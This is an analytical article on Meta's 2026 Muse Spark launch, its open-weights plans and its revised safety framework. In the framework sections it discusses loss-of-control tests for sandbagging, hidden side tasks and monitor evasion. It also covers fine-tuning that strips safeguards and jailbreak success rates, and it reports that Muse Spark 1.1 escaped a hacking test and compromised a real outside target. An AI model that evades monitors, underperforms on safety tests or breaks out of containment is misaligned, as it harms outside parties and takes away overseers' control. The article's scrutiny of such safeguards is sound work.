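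These examples refute the claim that there was no American option, but they are weaker evidence against the more defensible claim that no American open model was as good as the best Chinese ones. Siegler described the existing American options as smaller and less capable than their makers' closed products. A large open model from Meta could have improved on them.

To serve as an American alternative, Meta's open models would have to match DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, which developers would otherwise download, but not GPT or Claude. Withholding some of its largest models therefore made Meta's plan less useful for this purpose but did not rule it out. Developers would have a real alternative if the models Meta released were level with the best Chinese ones. If Meta released only small models, or waited to release larger ones until DeepSeek had newer models out, developers would have roughly what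 Google already gave them. The April report did not make clear which Meta intended.

A more basic problem with open weights as a national strategy is that Chinese companies can download them too. DeepSeek had built some of its smaller models on Llama, and Siegler counted this among the lessons Meta had learned "the hard way". The objection should matter to Wang in particular, who had written to President Trump in January 2025 about winning an AI war with China, according to his interviewer at CSIS. The best answer is that Chinese developers gain little from an American model because they already have world-class ones, while developers elsewhere gain a choice. But this answer gets weaker as the American model gets better, because a model good enough to win developers away from Qwen would also be worth copying.

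Wang's argument about values has a similar weakness. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model to give different answers on politics or history, so an open model is a less reliable way to export American values than a closed one. It might still export them in practice, because many developers train a model only for their own task and don't try to change its answers on those subjects.

According to Nolan (2026) in *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, Zuckerberg also argued for an open American alternative in an August essay, presenting Meta's open models as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot.

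### Alibaba's closed Qwen models

Axios presented Meta's plan as part of a wider retreat from openness. It gave the example of the Chinese company Alibaba, which had just withheld the weights of its strongest new Qwen models. Axios described this as "reversing its own open-source playbook".

Alibaba had released three closed models in three days. According to Ding (2026), in *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit*, the last was Qwen3.6-Plus, released on 2 April and designed for AI agents. Another was Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, audio, images and video. OODA Loop's *Alibaba's new multimodal AI model is not open source* noted that Qwen3.5-Omni's predecessor, from the previous September, had been open.

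Alibaba turned to closed models to earn income from its AI, as its online shopping business faced fierce competition in China. Ding wrote that closed models let the company keep more control and charge users directly. Alibaba had already raised some of its cloud and storage prices in March, by as much as 34%. The South China Morning Post reported the same shift at Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, according to Hwang's summary for the Korean site DigitalToday.

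But "reversing" is too strong a word for what Alibaba did. It had kept its first trillion-parameter model closed in September 2025, as Hwang also reported, so withholding its largest models was not new. In February 2026 Alibaba was still announcing the open release of Qwen3.5. When it launched Qwen3.6-Plus, it promised to open selected Qwen3.6 models in "developer-friendly sizes", according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises*.

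Alibaba kept that promise. It released the weights of two Qwen3.6 models, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 35 billion, of which 3 billion are active. It kept the more capable Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview closed, and later Qwen3.7-Max, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. This is close to the arrangement Axios' sources described for Meta, and it shows how small the open models can be. Llama 4 Maverick has more than ten times as many parameters as either open Qwen3.6 model.

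Alibaba's decision to close its best models left developers with fewer strong open ones, which made room for Meta. The Chinese competition that Wang wanted to answer also remained, because DeepSeek and MiniMax still preferred to open their models. But Alibaba owed much of Qwen's popularity to openness and still closed its best models once it needed them to earn money, and Meta was under similar pressure to earn a return on its AI spending.

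### The sceptics and Meta's record

People in open source doubted that Meta would release anything they considered open. The New Stack's *Open source leaders question whether Meta's Alexandr Wang will truly give away its AI models* reported that they objected to Meta's "openish" licensing, especially the commercial restrictions in the Llama licence. They also warned that open weights don't show how the developer trained a model, which creates governance problems. For example, a bank that has to tell a regulator what data shaped its model can't find the answer in the weights. This second objection would apply to most open-weight models, including Chinese ones, so it is not a reason to prefer Chinese models to Meta's.

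Siegler objected that the plan was not distinctive. In his view, Google and OpenAI already kept their best models closed and later released smaller, weaker ones, using safety as a partly legitimate excuse. He had predicted in July 2025 that Meta would end up doing the same, and he now considered himself right ("Bingo"). This was premature, because Axios had not reported that the open versions would be smaller or older. Siegler assumed they would be, based on what other companies had done, which was a sensible guess given how little Meta had committed to.

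He was also unimpressed by Meta's reach, pointing out that Meta had already put Llama into WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram and it hadn't worked. This shows that distribution can't make up for a weak model, but it could still help a good one, and Meta was betting that it now had one.

When accused of retreating from openness, Meta usually answered that it had never released everything. Zuckerberg told investors this in July 2025 and repeated it in a September 2026 interview. In that interview he also said it was "quite dangerous" for labs to train more advanced models and not release them at all, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*. He evidently saw a large difference between withholding a model's weights and denying the public any access to it.

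The answer is accurate, and Behemoth is an example. But it leaves out what had changed. Meta had made the Llama models it launched available to download from the start, so outside developers and Meta's own product teams could begin work at about the same time. Under the April plan, developers would wait for an unspecified version while Meta's apps used the original. When Muse Spark launched on 8 April, Siegler added a note to his article saying that the model was, "as expected", not open source, "to start, at least".

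## Muse Spark launches without its weights, April 2026

Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. People with a Facebook or Instagram login could use it for free, but only in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. In its newsroom announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said it would bring the model to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses over the following weeks. In an update on 12 May, Meta said the rollout had begun.

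Meta offered outside developers only a private API preview, limited to selected partners, and published no prices. Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), pointed out in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that this made the model even more proprietary than those of Meta's rivals, which any developer can pay to build on.

### Muse Spark was Avocado

Axios, which spoke to Meta for its launch story, identified Muse Spark as the model code-named Avocado. Reuters' *Meta unveils first AI model from costly superintelligence team* (2026) instead described it as part of a family of models that Meta called Avocado internally.

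In March, unnamed sources told the New York Times that Avocado would not come out before May, yet Meta launched Muse Spark in early April. If Avocado was a family of models, the sources may have meant a larger member of it. Meta may also have finished sooner than the sources expected.

The launch did not include Mango, the image and video model. Muse Spark accepts text, images and speech but produces only text. Kahn wrote that it could also produce images, probably because the Meta AI assistant can. Willison (2026), in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark*, found that the assistant makes images by calling a separate image generator, which he guessed was a version of Meta's older model Emu.

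### How the model works

In a technical post also called *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta described the model as a "natively multimodal reasoning model", meaning that Meta built it to handle images from the start and that it works through a problem in steps before it answers. It was Meta's first reasoning model. In one of the post's examples, a user uploads a photo of a coffee machine, and the model labels the parts and builds a small web page that explains how to make a latte.

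The model can also use tools, which are programs it calls on while working. Willison asked the assistant to list its tools and got back descriptions of 16. Some are common in chatbots, such as searching the web and running Python code. Others depend on Meta's own data, including one that searches Instagram, Threads and Facebook for posts since January 2025 that the user is allowed to see. A chatbot can be wrong about its own tools, but the several that Willison tried worked.

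These tools run on Meta's servers, so even a complete release of Muse Spark's weights would leave developers without part of what people use in Meta AI. The tools may be the "pieces" that Axios' sources had said would stay proprietary.

For hard problems, Meta announced a "Contemplating" mode, in which several instances of the model, called agents, work on a question separately and at the same time. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, the system generates solutions, refines them over several rounds and combines them into one answer. A single agent could also improve its answer by thinking for longer, but the user would have to wait longer. Agents working in parallel use more computing power but take about the same time as a single agent.

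Meta reported that Contemplating mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares this with the 39.9% that an independent tester measured without the mode. That comparison probably overstates how much the parallel agents helped. VentureBeat reports that, by Meta's own count, the model scored 50.4% in its ordinary mode with tools. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts Muse Spark multimodal reasoning model* (2026) puts the gain from Contemplating mode at about eight points, which is consistent with a rise from 50.4% to 58%. Most users couldn't try the mode on launch day because Meta was introducing it gradually.

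### The claim about training efficiency

Meta said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute", meaning less than a tenth of the computing used to train Maverick. To measure this, Meta trained a series of small models with its new method and fitted a scaling law to them, which is a curve relating training compute to performance. It then compared how much compute different methods needed to reach the same performance.

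The claim covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. It doesn't show how much computing Meta used for Muse Spark, which is far more capable than Maverick and went through further training. The claim also depends on a curve fitted to small models, which outsiders could not check without access to the models.

"Thought compression" is a separate technique that reduces the computation needed to answer, though both VentureBeat and The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) credited it with the saving. It is used in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Meta rewarded correct answers and penalised long reasoning. On some tests, including a mathematics competition, the model first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then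 pushed it to solve problems with far fewer tokens, before it lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

Independent measurements support the claim that Muse Spark uses relatively few tokens. *Muse Spark* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Meta's model produced 58 million tokens in completing the ten benchmarks that make up the firm's Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced 120 million and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 157 million. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 57 million and scored higher than Muse Spark.

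Meta was planning larger models, so it also wanted to show that reinforcement learning gave predictable gains. It tracked how often Muse Spark solved a training problem in one attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Meta reported that both rates rose steadily. If training had only taught the model to repeat the approach it already used most, the first rate would have risen while the second stalled. Meta also reported that the model improved on problems it had not seen in training.

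### Benchmark results in April 2026

Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, fourth among the leading models. Maverick had scored 18 and Scout 13 at release, but neither was a reasoning model, so part of the jump comes from adding reasoning, which rivals already used. Vals AI, a second independent tester, placed Muse Spark third on its own index, with 65.66% (*Muse Spark*, 2026).

The table compares Muse Spark with the best score among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

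| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | Best of the three rivals | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Ten benchmarks combined | 52 | 57 (Gemini and GPT) | Artificial Analysis |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Understanding scientific charts | 86.4% | 82.8% (GPT) | Meta |
| HealthBench Hard | Difficult health questions | 42.8% | 40.1% (GPT) | Meta |
| MMMU-Pro | Problems that include images | 80.5% | 82.4% (Gemini) | Artificial Analysis |
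| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 39.9% | 44.7% (Gemini) | Artificial Analysis |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 89.5% | 94.3% (Gemini) | Meta |
| Coding Index | Several programming tests combined | 47 | 57 (GPT) | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA | Office and professional tasks (a rating, not a percentage) | 1427 | 1676 (GPT) | Artificial Analysis |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 42.5% | 76.5% (Gemini) | Meta |

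Muse Spark did best in reading charts and in health, where it led its rivals. These areas matter most to a company with camera glasses and a consumer assistant. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data for health. Muse Spark beat GPT-5.4 in health by less than three points, while the other two rivals scored about half as much as Muse Spark or less.

Programming was still a weakness, as the leaks in March had suggested, but the model's largest deficit was in the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Meta's methodology document lists only four tests for Contemplating mode, which uses parallel agents, and ARC-AGI-2 is not among them. The score therefore does not measure how well parallel agents handle such puzzles, although The Next Web attributed it to that mode and concluded that parallel agents had not closed the gap.

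After the Llama 4 affair, there was good reason to ask whether Meta was reporting its results honestly. Its methodology was fair to rivals in one important respect, because when Meta had both a rival's published score and its own measurement, it generally used the higher one. The fairness of the comparison was less certain on tasks involving web browsing and other tools. Meta ran some rivals in a setup designed for its own models, and acknowledged that this might not bring out their best performance. Meta's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 in one browsing test, 74.8% to 73.7%, is too small to mean much under those conditions.

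Independent testers got similar results when they repeated Meta's tests. Artificial Analysis measured 80.5% on MMMU-Pro, compared with Meta's reported 80.4%, and 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, compared with Meta's 42.8%. However, it tested the model through early access that Meta provided. Nobody outside Meta could download Muse Spark to check it, as users had done with Maverick, so people had to trust that the app used the same version the testers had seen.

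These scores are from April 2026, and newer models have since scored higher. By August, Artificial Analysis (2026) was comparing Muse Spark 1.2 with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Later rankings on Vals AI's page place the original Muse Spark as low as 97th of 129 models on one test.

### What Meta and Wang promised

Meta mentioned open versions once in its newsroom announcement, writing near the end that "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". The longer technical post, which developers were more likely to read, did not mention open weights. Wang was somewhat firmer on X, writing that Meta was opening a private API preview "with plans to open-source future versions". On Threads, Zuckerberg promised new open models.

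Axios' launch story described plans to open a version of Muse Spark itself, but Meta and Wang spoke only of "future versions". Meta could have kept its word by opening only a successor. Neither Meta nor Wang gave a date, a size or a licence, and neither mentioned the safety check or the closed larger models that Axios had reported on 6 April. Someone who read only the launch statements might have expected Meta to open every later model.

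VentureBeat made Wang's promise sound broader by shortening it. In the original post, which Willison reproduced in full, Wang wrote that bigger models were in development and, in a separate sentence about the API, that Meta planned to open future versions. VentureBeat joined the two statements, so Wang appeared to promise open versions of the bigger models. He may have hoped to open those models too, but he did not say so in the post.

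### What Meta disclosed and what it kept back

Meta was more secretive about Muse Spark than it had been about Llama 4.

| | Published at launch |
|---|---|
| Weights | None |
| Size | No parameter count, only that the model was "small and fast by design" |
| Architecture | That Meta had improved it, without a description |
| Training data | That physicians had helped with the health data and that Meta had filtered the pretraining data for safety, but no account of the sources |
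| Training method | An outline of the main stages, with graphs |
| Code | None |
| Benchmarks | Scores, and a document explaining how Meta ran the tests |
| Safety tests | A summary |

Meta gave the full safety results in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 28 April, twenty days after the launch.

Without a parameter count, developers hoping for an open version could not work out what hardware they would need, unlike with Llama 4. Meta called the model "small" but didn't say what it was comparing it with, and a model that is small compared with Behemoth could still be too big for any single chip.

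Zuckerberg had told investors that size was one reason for keeping some models closed. That reason could apply to the larger models Meta was developing, but it is a poor explanation for withholding the weights of Muse Spark, which was described as small.

The Next Web suggested a more convincing motive. A company trying to catch up gives its design advances to rivals if it publishes them. Meta's silence about the architecture fits this explanation. If Meta had only wanted to stop other companies from hosting the model, it could have withheld the weights and still described the design, as it did with Behemoth.

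### Investors and developers

Meta's shares rose 6.5% that day, according to SiliconANGLE; other outlets reported gains between 6% and about 9%. Part of the rise came from a broader rally, in which the technology-heavy Nasdaq gained 2.8% as investors worried less about the war in Iran. The rest probably reflects relief that Meta had a competitive model. Benzinga's *Meta Bets Big On Superintelligence With Muse Spark Launch* (2026) cited an analyst who saw "significant" potential to make money from the model, though Meta did not charge anyone for it at launch.

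Many developers were disappointed. Developers had downloaded Llama models 1.2 billion times by early 2026, according to VentureBeat, and some had built their products on them. VentureBeat reported that some developers thought Meta had to change course after Llama 4 failed to catch on, while others accused the company of "closing the gates" as soon as it had a competitive model. *Life After Llama* calls the change "a significant loss for the developer community". In July, the developer Osmani wrote that the closed release had "landed as a loss" for many people. He understood Meta's decision but hoped it would reconsider.

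Willison tests every new model by asking it to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. He prefers to use an API, because a chatbot may add hidden instructions that affect the result, but on his first day with Muse Spark he had to use Meta's chatbot. Its quick mode mangled the bicycle, and its slower mode drew a decent pelican in a helmet. He wrote that the real test would be what people could build with the model, and that he hoped Meta would return to open releases, because the Llama 3 family had included excellent models that ran on a laptop.

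Several commentators saw the launch as a reversal of Meta's policy. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called it a "pivot" from the company's open-source strategy. Parekh, in *AI: Meta's closed Muse Spark enters the arena*, wrote that Zuckerberg had abandoned that strategy nine months earlier, but thought the new model seemed "good enough". *First Take* (2026), from the research firm Gartner, described a transition to "a proprietary model strategy".

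Meta's practice had changed, but Gartner's conclusion about the company's strategy was less well supported. It rested on one closed launch, and Meta had announced plans for open versions the same day. Those plans were vague enough to justify doubt, but Meta released Muse Spark Open six months later.

Meta also left open whether it would make another Llama model. When VentureBeat asked whether Meta had stopped developing the family, a spokesperson answered that "our current Llama models will continue to be available as open source".

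## The safety rules Meta adopted for releasing weights

According to Axios' sources, Meta would open its new models only after checking that they did not add "new levels" of safety risk. The rules for such checks are in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose change log dates the second version to 7 April 2026, the day after Axios' report. In Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which came out with Muse Spark on 8 April, the company called this version "more rigorous" than the first, from February 2025. It said the same standards applied to open models, closed models and those available through an API. The new version is stricter about which models count as dangerous, but more permissive about what Meta may then do with them. (Meta has since revised the framework again.)

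The rules cover only catastrophic risks and only what Meta calls Frontier AI. A model counts as Frontier AI if Meta used at least 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train it, or if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also counts if it is likely to match a model that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. The rules therefore might not apply to a small, weak open model, but they would apply to an open copy of Muse Spark, because Meta rated Muse Spark "high" risk before adding safeguards.

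### From threat scenario to decision

Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as a small group with little training acquiring a biological weapon. For each outcome, its own experts and sometimes outside ones write threat scenarios describing how a model could help bring it about. They then list the abilities a model would need in order to help. Meta publishes short versions of the scenarios and withholds the detailed steps.

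An outcome goes on the list only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last requirement excludes harms that build up slowly or that people could partly repair. Meta acknowledges that these harms can be serious but leaves them to its other safety processes.

The "net new" requirement partly explains what Meta compares a model with, which Axios' report left open. Under the 2025 version, an outcome qualified only if people could not already cause it with existing tools. Read literally, those tools included AI models, so a dangerous model from another company could have taken an outcome off Meta's list. Under the 2026 version, the comparison is with what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI", so the existence of a capable Chinese model no longer takes any outcome off the list.

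Other companies' models can still affect how Meta rates its own. Meta bases its ratings partly on uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task. The control group in these studies may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. A new model that helps no more than one already available would show no uplift, even if both were dangerous. Meta does not explain which comparison should prevail in such a case.

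Once Meta has scenarios, it tests the model, typically before adding safeguards. It may train a "helpful-only" version that never refuses, so refusals do not hide what the model can do. It also gives the model tools and plenty of computing time. Meta keeps some tests secret from the teams that train the model so they cannot tune it to pass. If the model does well, Meta moves on to harder tests, expert attempts to misuse the model, or uplift studies.

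The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign a risk rating. Meta adds the safeguards that the rating calls for, attacks them to see whether they hold, and judges the remaining risk. The company can then approve the model or demand more tests or safeguards. It must also publish a preparedness report with the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for the decision, though it may redact trade secrets.

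### The three domains

The chemical and biological scenarios differ mainly in the attacker's skill. In some, people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact. In the others, skilled and well-funded groups produce a high-impact weapon equivalent to a known one, or develop a biological weapon with new capabilities.

Meta considers three kinds of cyberattack. A model might help someone break into a typical organisation's network far more cheaply than before. It might discover and exploit flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. Or it might automate fraud, for example by running thousands of fake accounts that win victims' trust over long conversations. Meta counts an attack only if it would cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

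Loss of control is new in the 2026 version. Meta defines it as a situation in which people cannot direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way of regaining that ability. Since it is hard to list every disaster that might follow, Meta concentrates on its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and monitor it afterwards, both of which would probably have to fail before one occurred.

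In this domain, Meta first tests whether the model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, deliberately perform differently on safety tests, or carry out a hidden side task without doing its main task much worse. If the model can do any of these, Meta runs harder tests, such as whether it can do the research of a senior engineer at Meta or evade a monitoring system.

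Meta also considers how a model tends to behave. Meta's example criteria for a model that reaches the checkpoints are a score of at least 40% on MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure, and at most 50% on a test of harmful actions by AI agents. The second limit is lenient. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, just under the limit, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

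Releasing weights matters most for the first two domains, where the danger comes mainly from people misusing a model. Meta considers loss of control about equally likely with any deployment, including use inside the company. It also lists nuclear and radiological risks and AI control of physical machines as research areas, but considers the available tests too immature to guide decisions.

### The ratings in 2025 and 2026

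Both versions have three ratings. The wording of the older ones comes from the first framework, Meta (2025).

| Rating | Test in 2025 | Result in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | "Stop development" | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | "Develop with mitigations" |
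| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it | "Do not release" | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | No significant uplift | "Release" | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario | "Deploy" |

A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if it is an essential controlling factor. The 2025 version added that the scenario would not occur without that model. A model only has to be a material factor to "substantially contribute". If an attacker could get the same help from either of two models, neither would be essential, but each could still be a material factor.

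According to Meta's change log, "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" for both the high and the critical rating. This overstates the change to the high rating, which already required only "significant uplift" in 2025. The rules tightened mainly for the critical rating, which a model can now receive for a substantial contribution during development.

Meta tightened other parts too. The hacking scenario used to involve a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection. It now involves a network with typical security, which a weaker model could break into. Meta also removed a 2025 rule that applied when a model enabled a threat scenario. The rule let Meta look for other barriers to the catastrophe, add them to the framework as new scenarios, and move the model down from critical to high.

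The restrictions attached to each rating became looser, though by less than the headings suggest. In 2025, a high rating also came with an instruction to reduce the risk to moderate, after which Meta could presumably release the model. The 2026 rating describes the model before safeguards, so the model keeps that rating when Meta deploys it. In July, for example, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was high-risk in both biology and cybersecurity without safeguards, but released it after judging the remaining risk "moderate or lower", according to its evaluation report (Meta (2026)).

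The rules for the critical rating changed more. Under the old rules, Meta would pause development as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, and would not resume until it had found adequate safeguards. The new text still requires tested safeguards before development can continue, but the accompanying table requires only that risks be "within acceptable levels", which it does not define. Meta also dropped specific limits on access. In 2025, only a core research team could use a high-risk model, and only a few experts could use a critical one. The new rules call for "heightened access controls" without specifying who may have access.

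More models will therefore probably be rated high or critical than under the old rules, but Meta can now continue developing or deploying a model with either rating once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

### The hacking rule, worked through

In 2025 Meta wrote that the science of testing was not good enough to set fixed numerical limits. The 2026 version of its safety rules includes some, and the clearest is for hacking.

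Meta first gives the model simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which it must break into a single weakly defended machine or solve a similar puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. Meta scores the model by pass@10, the chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@10 equals 1 − (1 − p)^10, so a model that succeeds 13% of the time has a pass@10 of about 75%.

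That is the level at which Meta has to look further. If the model stays below 75% in every category of challenges, Meta rates its risk from hacking "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in even one, it gets a provisional high rating, and Meta may not deploy it in the planned way until it has finished harder tests. (One sentence in the published rule has this backwards, sending models *below* the threshold on to the harder tests, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

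Suppose a category has 20 challenges. The model always solves 12 of them, solves another four on one attempt in five, and never solves the last four. On a single attempt it averages 64%, which looks safe. But with ten attempts, its chance of solving each of the four it sometimes solves rises from 20% to about 89%. Its pass@10 is then about 78%, and Meta has to continue. Counting ten attempts is sensible because a hacker whose first attack fails can usually try again.

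The harder tests are much closer to real attacks. One of Meta's examples for a final high rating is a model that takes over a simulated corporate network from start to finish, without setting off an alarm, at least once in ten attempts. Another is a model that produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. By April 2026 this second standard was within reach of the best models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them.

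The result applies only to the planned form of release. When Meta tests a model for release through an API, it gives the model tools and extra software. Before publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model, it must also test the model after fine-tuning it to improve its hacking. If a model reached 70% as an API service and 80% after such training, Meta could offer it through the API without further hacking tests, but could not release the weights until the model had been through the harder tests.

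### The biology rule, worked through

Meta gives no number at which a model's abilities in biology become dangerous. Its experts decide from a mixture of tests, partly by comparing the model with human specialists. Meta does give numbers for safeguards, but it offers them as an example and may make them stricter.

The rules refer to BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. If a model is rated above moderate, Meta wants it to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests when the user asks plainly. When the user tries to trick the model, the minimum is 40% "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical collection.

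If Meta tested the model on 200 requests, the model would have to handle at least 160 safely. Meta would then repeat the test with each kind of attack, such as presenting the requests as fiction, and the model would have to handle at least 80 safely every time. If it handled 180 safely against each of nine attacks but only 70 against the tenth, it would fail. This is the natural reading of the rule, and it is sensible because an attacker will use whichever trick works best.

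But 40% is a low bar, because it allows the model to give unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the requests under attack. If an attacker can make three independent attempts, each with a 60% chance of success, at least one will work about 94% of the time. Meta counts ten attempts when it measures how well a model can hack, but it does not mention repeated attempts by an attacker in its example for refusals.

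This is less worrying for a closed model, because Meta can also watch for people who keep asking and cut them off.

### What changes when Meta releases the weights

The framework allows open releases of high-risk models only if the residual risk is moderate or lower, the same limit as for closed models. Meta must assess that risk for the form in which it releases the model. For a closed model, Meta assumes that attackers can only send requests and try to trick the model into answering, but for open weights it must also consider attackers who can retrain the model.

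Meta must also estimate how dangerous such retraining could make the model. It does this through "domain-specific capability training", which means training the model further in a dangerous field and then testing it again. A model with moderate knowledge of viruses, for example, might learn a lot from a small set of expert texts. Meta intends the result as an upper limit on the model's abilities, but it promises only to "attempt" to find one. Outsiders may later have better data or methods, and Meta cannot withdraw the weights once it has released them.

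The biology rule shows why a closed model's safety results do not apply to an open version. Suppose a model handles 96% of the BioTIER requests safely on Meta's servers, where a separate filter blocks many dangerous answers. Without the filter, it handles 85% safely, falling to 10% after some retraining. The closed model easily passes the first part of the rule, and the open version still passes when used as released. But the open version fails the 40% test if retraining counts as an attack, which it should under Meta's own assumptions about open weights.

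Those percentages are invented, but Muse Spark's real figure has the same limitation. Its 98% on BioTIER came from the system running on Meta's servers with safeguards in place. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would not have the weights. Its rating of the closed model therefore could not have justified an open release.

Applied strictly, these rules make it hard to release the weights of any model that is high-risk before safeguards. The safeguards that Meta runs on its own servers do not count once the weights are released, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable built-in safeguards. Meta would need a less capable version or a model that had never learned the dangerous material well. It could also try to show that the model's refusals survive retraining, but the framework does not specify what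 evidence would be enough.

When Meta opens a previously closed model, it also has to update the model's preparedness report. It must judge the residual risk before the release, but only has to publish the update "promptly", so outsiders might see the evidence only after the weights are public. With a closed model, they could still persuade Meta to correct a mistake at that point.

Finally, Meta removed its 2025 statement that, in line with the framework, "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". In the 2026 version, Meta still praises the transparency that comes from sharing weights. The removal fits the more limited plan that Axios had reported.

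### Who decides

The 2025 framework left the release decision to an unnamed "leadership team". The new one names two officials, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so it is at least clear who is responsible.

The rules are less clear about how the Chief AI Officer and the Director share the decision. Under one passage, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director approves a model. Another has the Director carry out the process but requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. Neither passage covers what happens if they disagree. The Director would be in a weak position, since the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director and is responsible for providing the team's staff, money and computing power.

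Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* describes an internal memo according to which he personally headed TBD Lab, where Meta trains its largest models. The person who approves a model's release is therefore also responsible for building it, and a delay would embarrass him. This gives the public little reason to trust a close decision in favour of release, although it also means Wang can order the developers to fix a problem and give them the resources to do so.

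The two officials were the main decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk ratings, and they consulted Meta's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. Meta says the process ended in agreement on how to deploy the model and sign-off on the ratings. Its report mentions no disagreement and no outside body with the power to block the launch.

Meta lists several checks on them. Every new launch at the company must pass a risk review, an internal governance team periodically examines how Meta manages risk, and the board of directors oversees product and regulatory compliance. Meta is also developing a way for employees to report violations of the framework confidentially or anonymously, with protection from retaliation. However, those reports would go to the governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, and the last two are the people whose decisions an employee would be most likely to question.

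The company-wide review may also involve less human judgement than it used to. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) described internal documents, obtained by NPR, about plans to have AI assess the risks of product changes, including AI safety cases that employees had previously reviewed. Meta replied that AI would take over only "low-risk decisions". Launching a frontier model should not be one of those, so the documents are only weak evidence about how Meta reviews its most capable models.

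### Outside assessments

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published grades from seven independent experts for nine AI companies. Meta received a D+ overall, a C- for its safety framework and a D+ for governance. It ranked fourth, up from sixth in the previous edition. The highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+.

The reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling" but thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They also objected that Meta kept "thresholds undisclosed". That is true for biological abilities, for which Meta gives no number, but too broad a criticism of the whole framework. The hacking and loss-of-control rules contain quantitative elements, according to the Future of Life Institute's own appendix.

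The reviewers' criticism of governance is harder to answer. They found that the framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, and recommended that Meta set up a way to audit its compliance. The internal governance team is not a substitute because it is part of the company it would audit. The institute suggests that new laws may help, citing independent audit requirements in Illinois. The reviewers also doubted that employees would feel free to speak up, even if the written policy allowed it, since Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases.

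The reviewers named Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as four leading companies that had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) is mainly about this finding. The criticism is fair for Meta's critical rating, which no longer includes "Stop development". It would be less fair for the high rating, because the old rules already let Meta release a model with that rating once it had reduced the risk.

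On 5 August Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had accidentally reached the public internet during a hacking test and compromised a real target outside the company. Two days later Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg with concerns about how Meta contained its models and who authorised it to reduce their safeguards during tests.

The second concern applies directly to open releases, because they require Meta to make a model more dangerous than the version it plans to publish. The framework puts the Chief AI Officer in charge of the whole testing process but does not set out a separate approval step for hazardous tests. It also lists losing the ability to contain an AI system as a threat that needs more research, so the required loss-of-control tests did not yet cover it.

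## Muse Spark's safety tests and the choice to keep it closed

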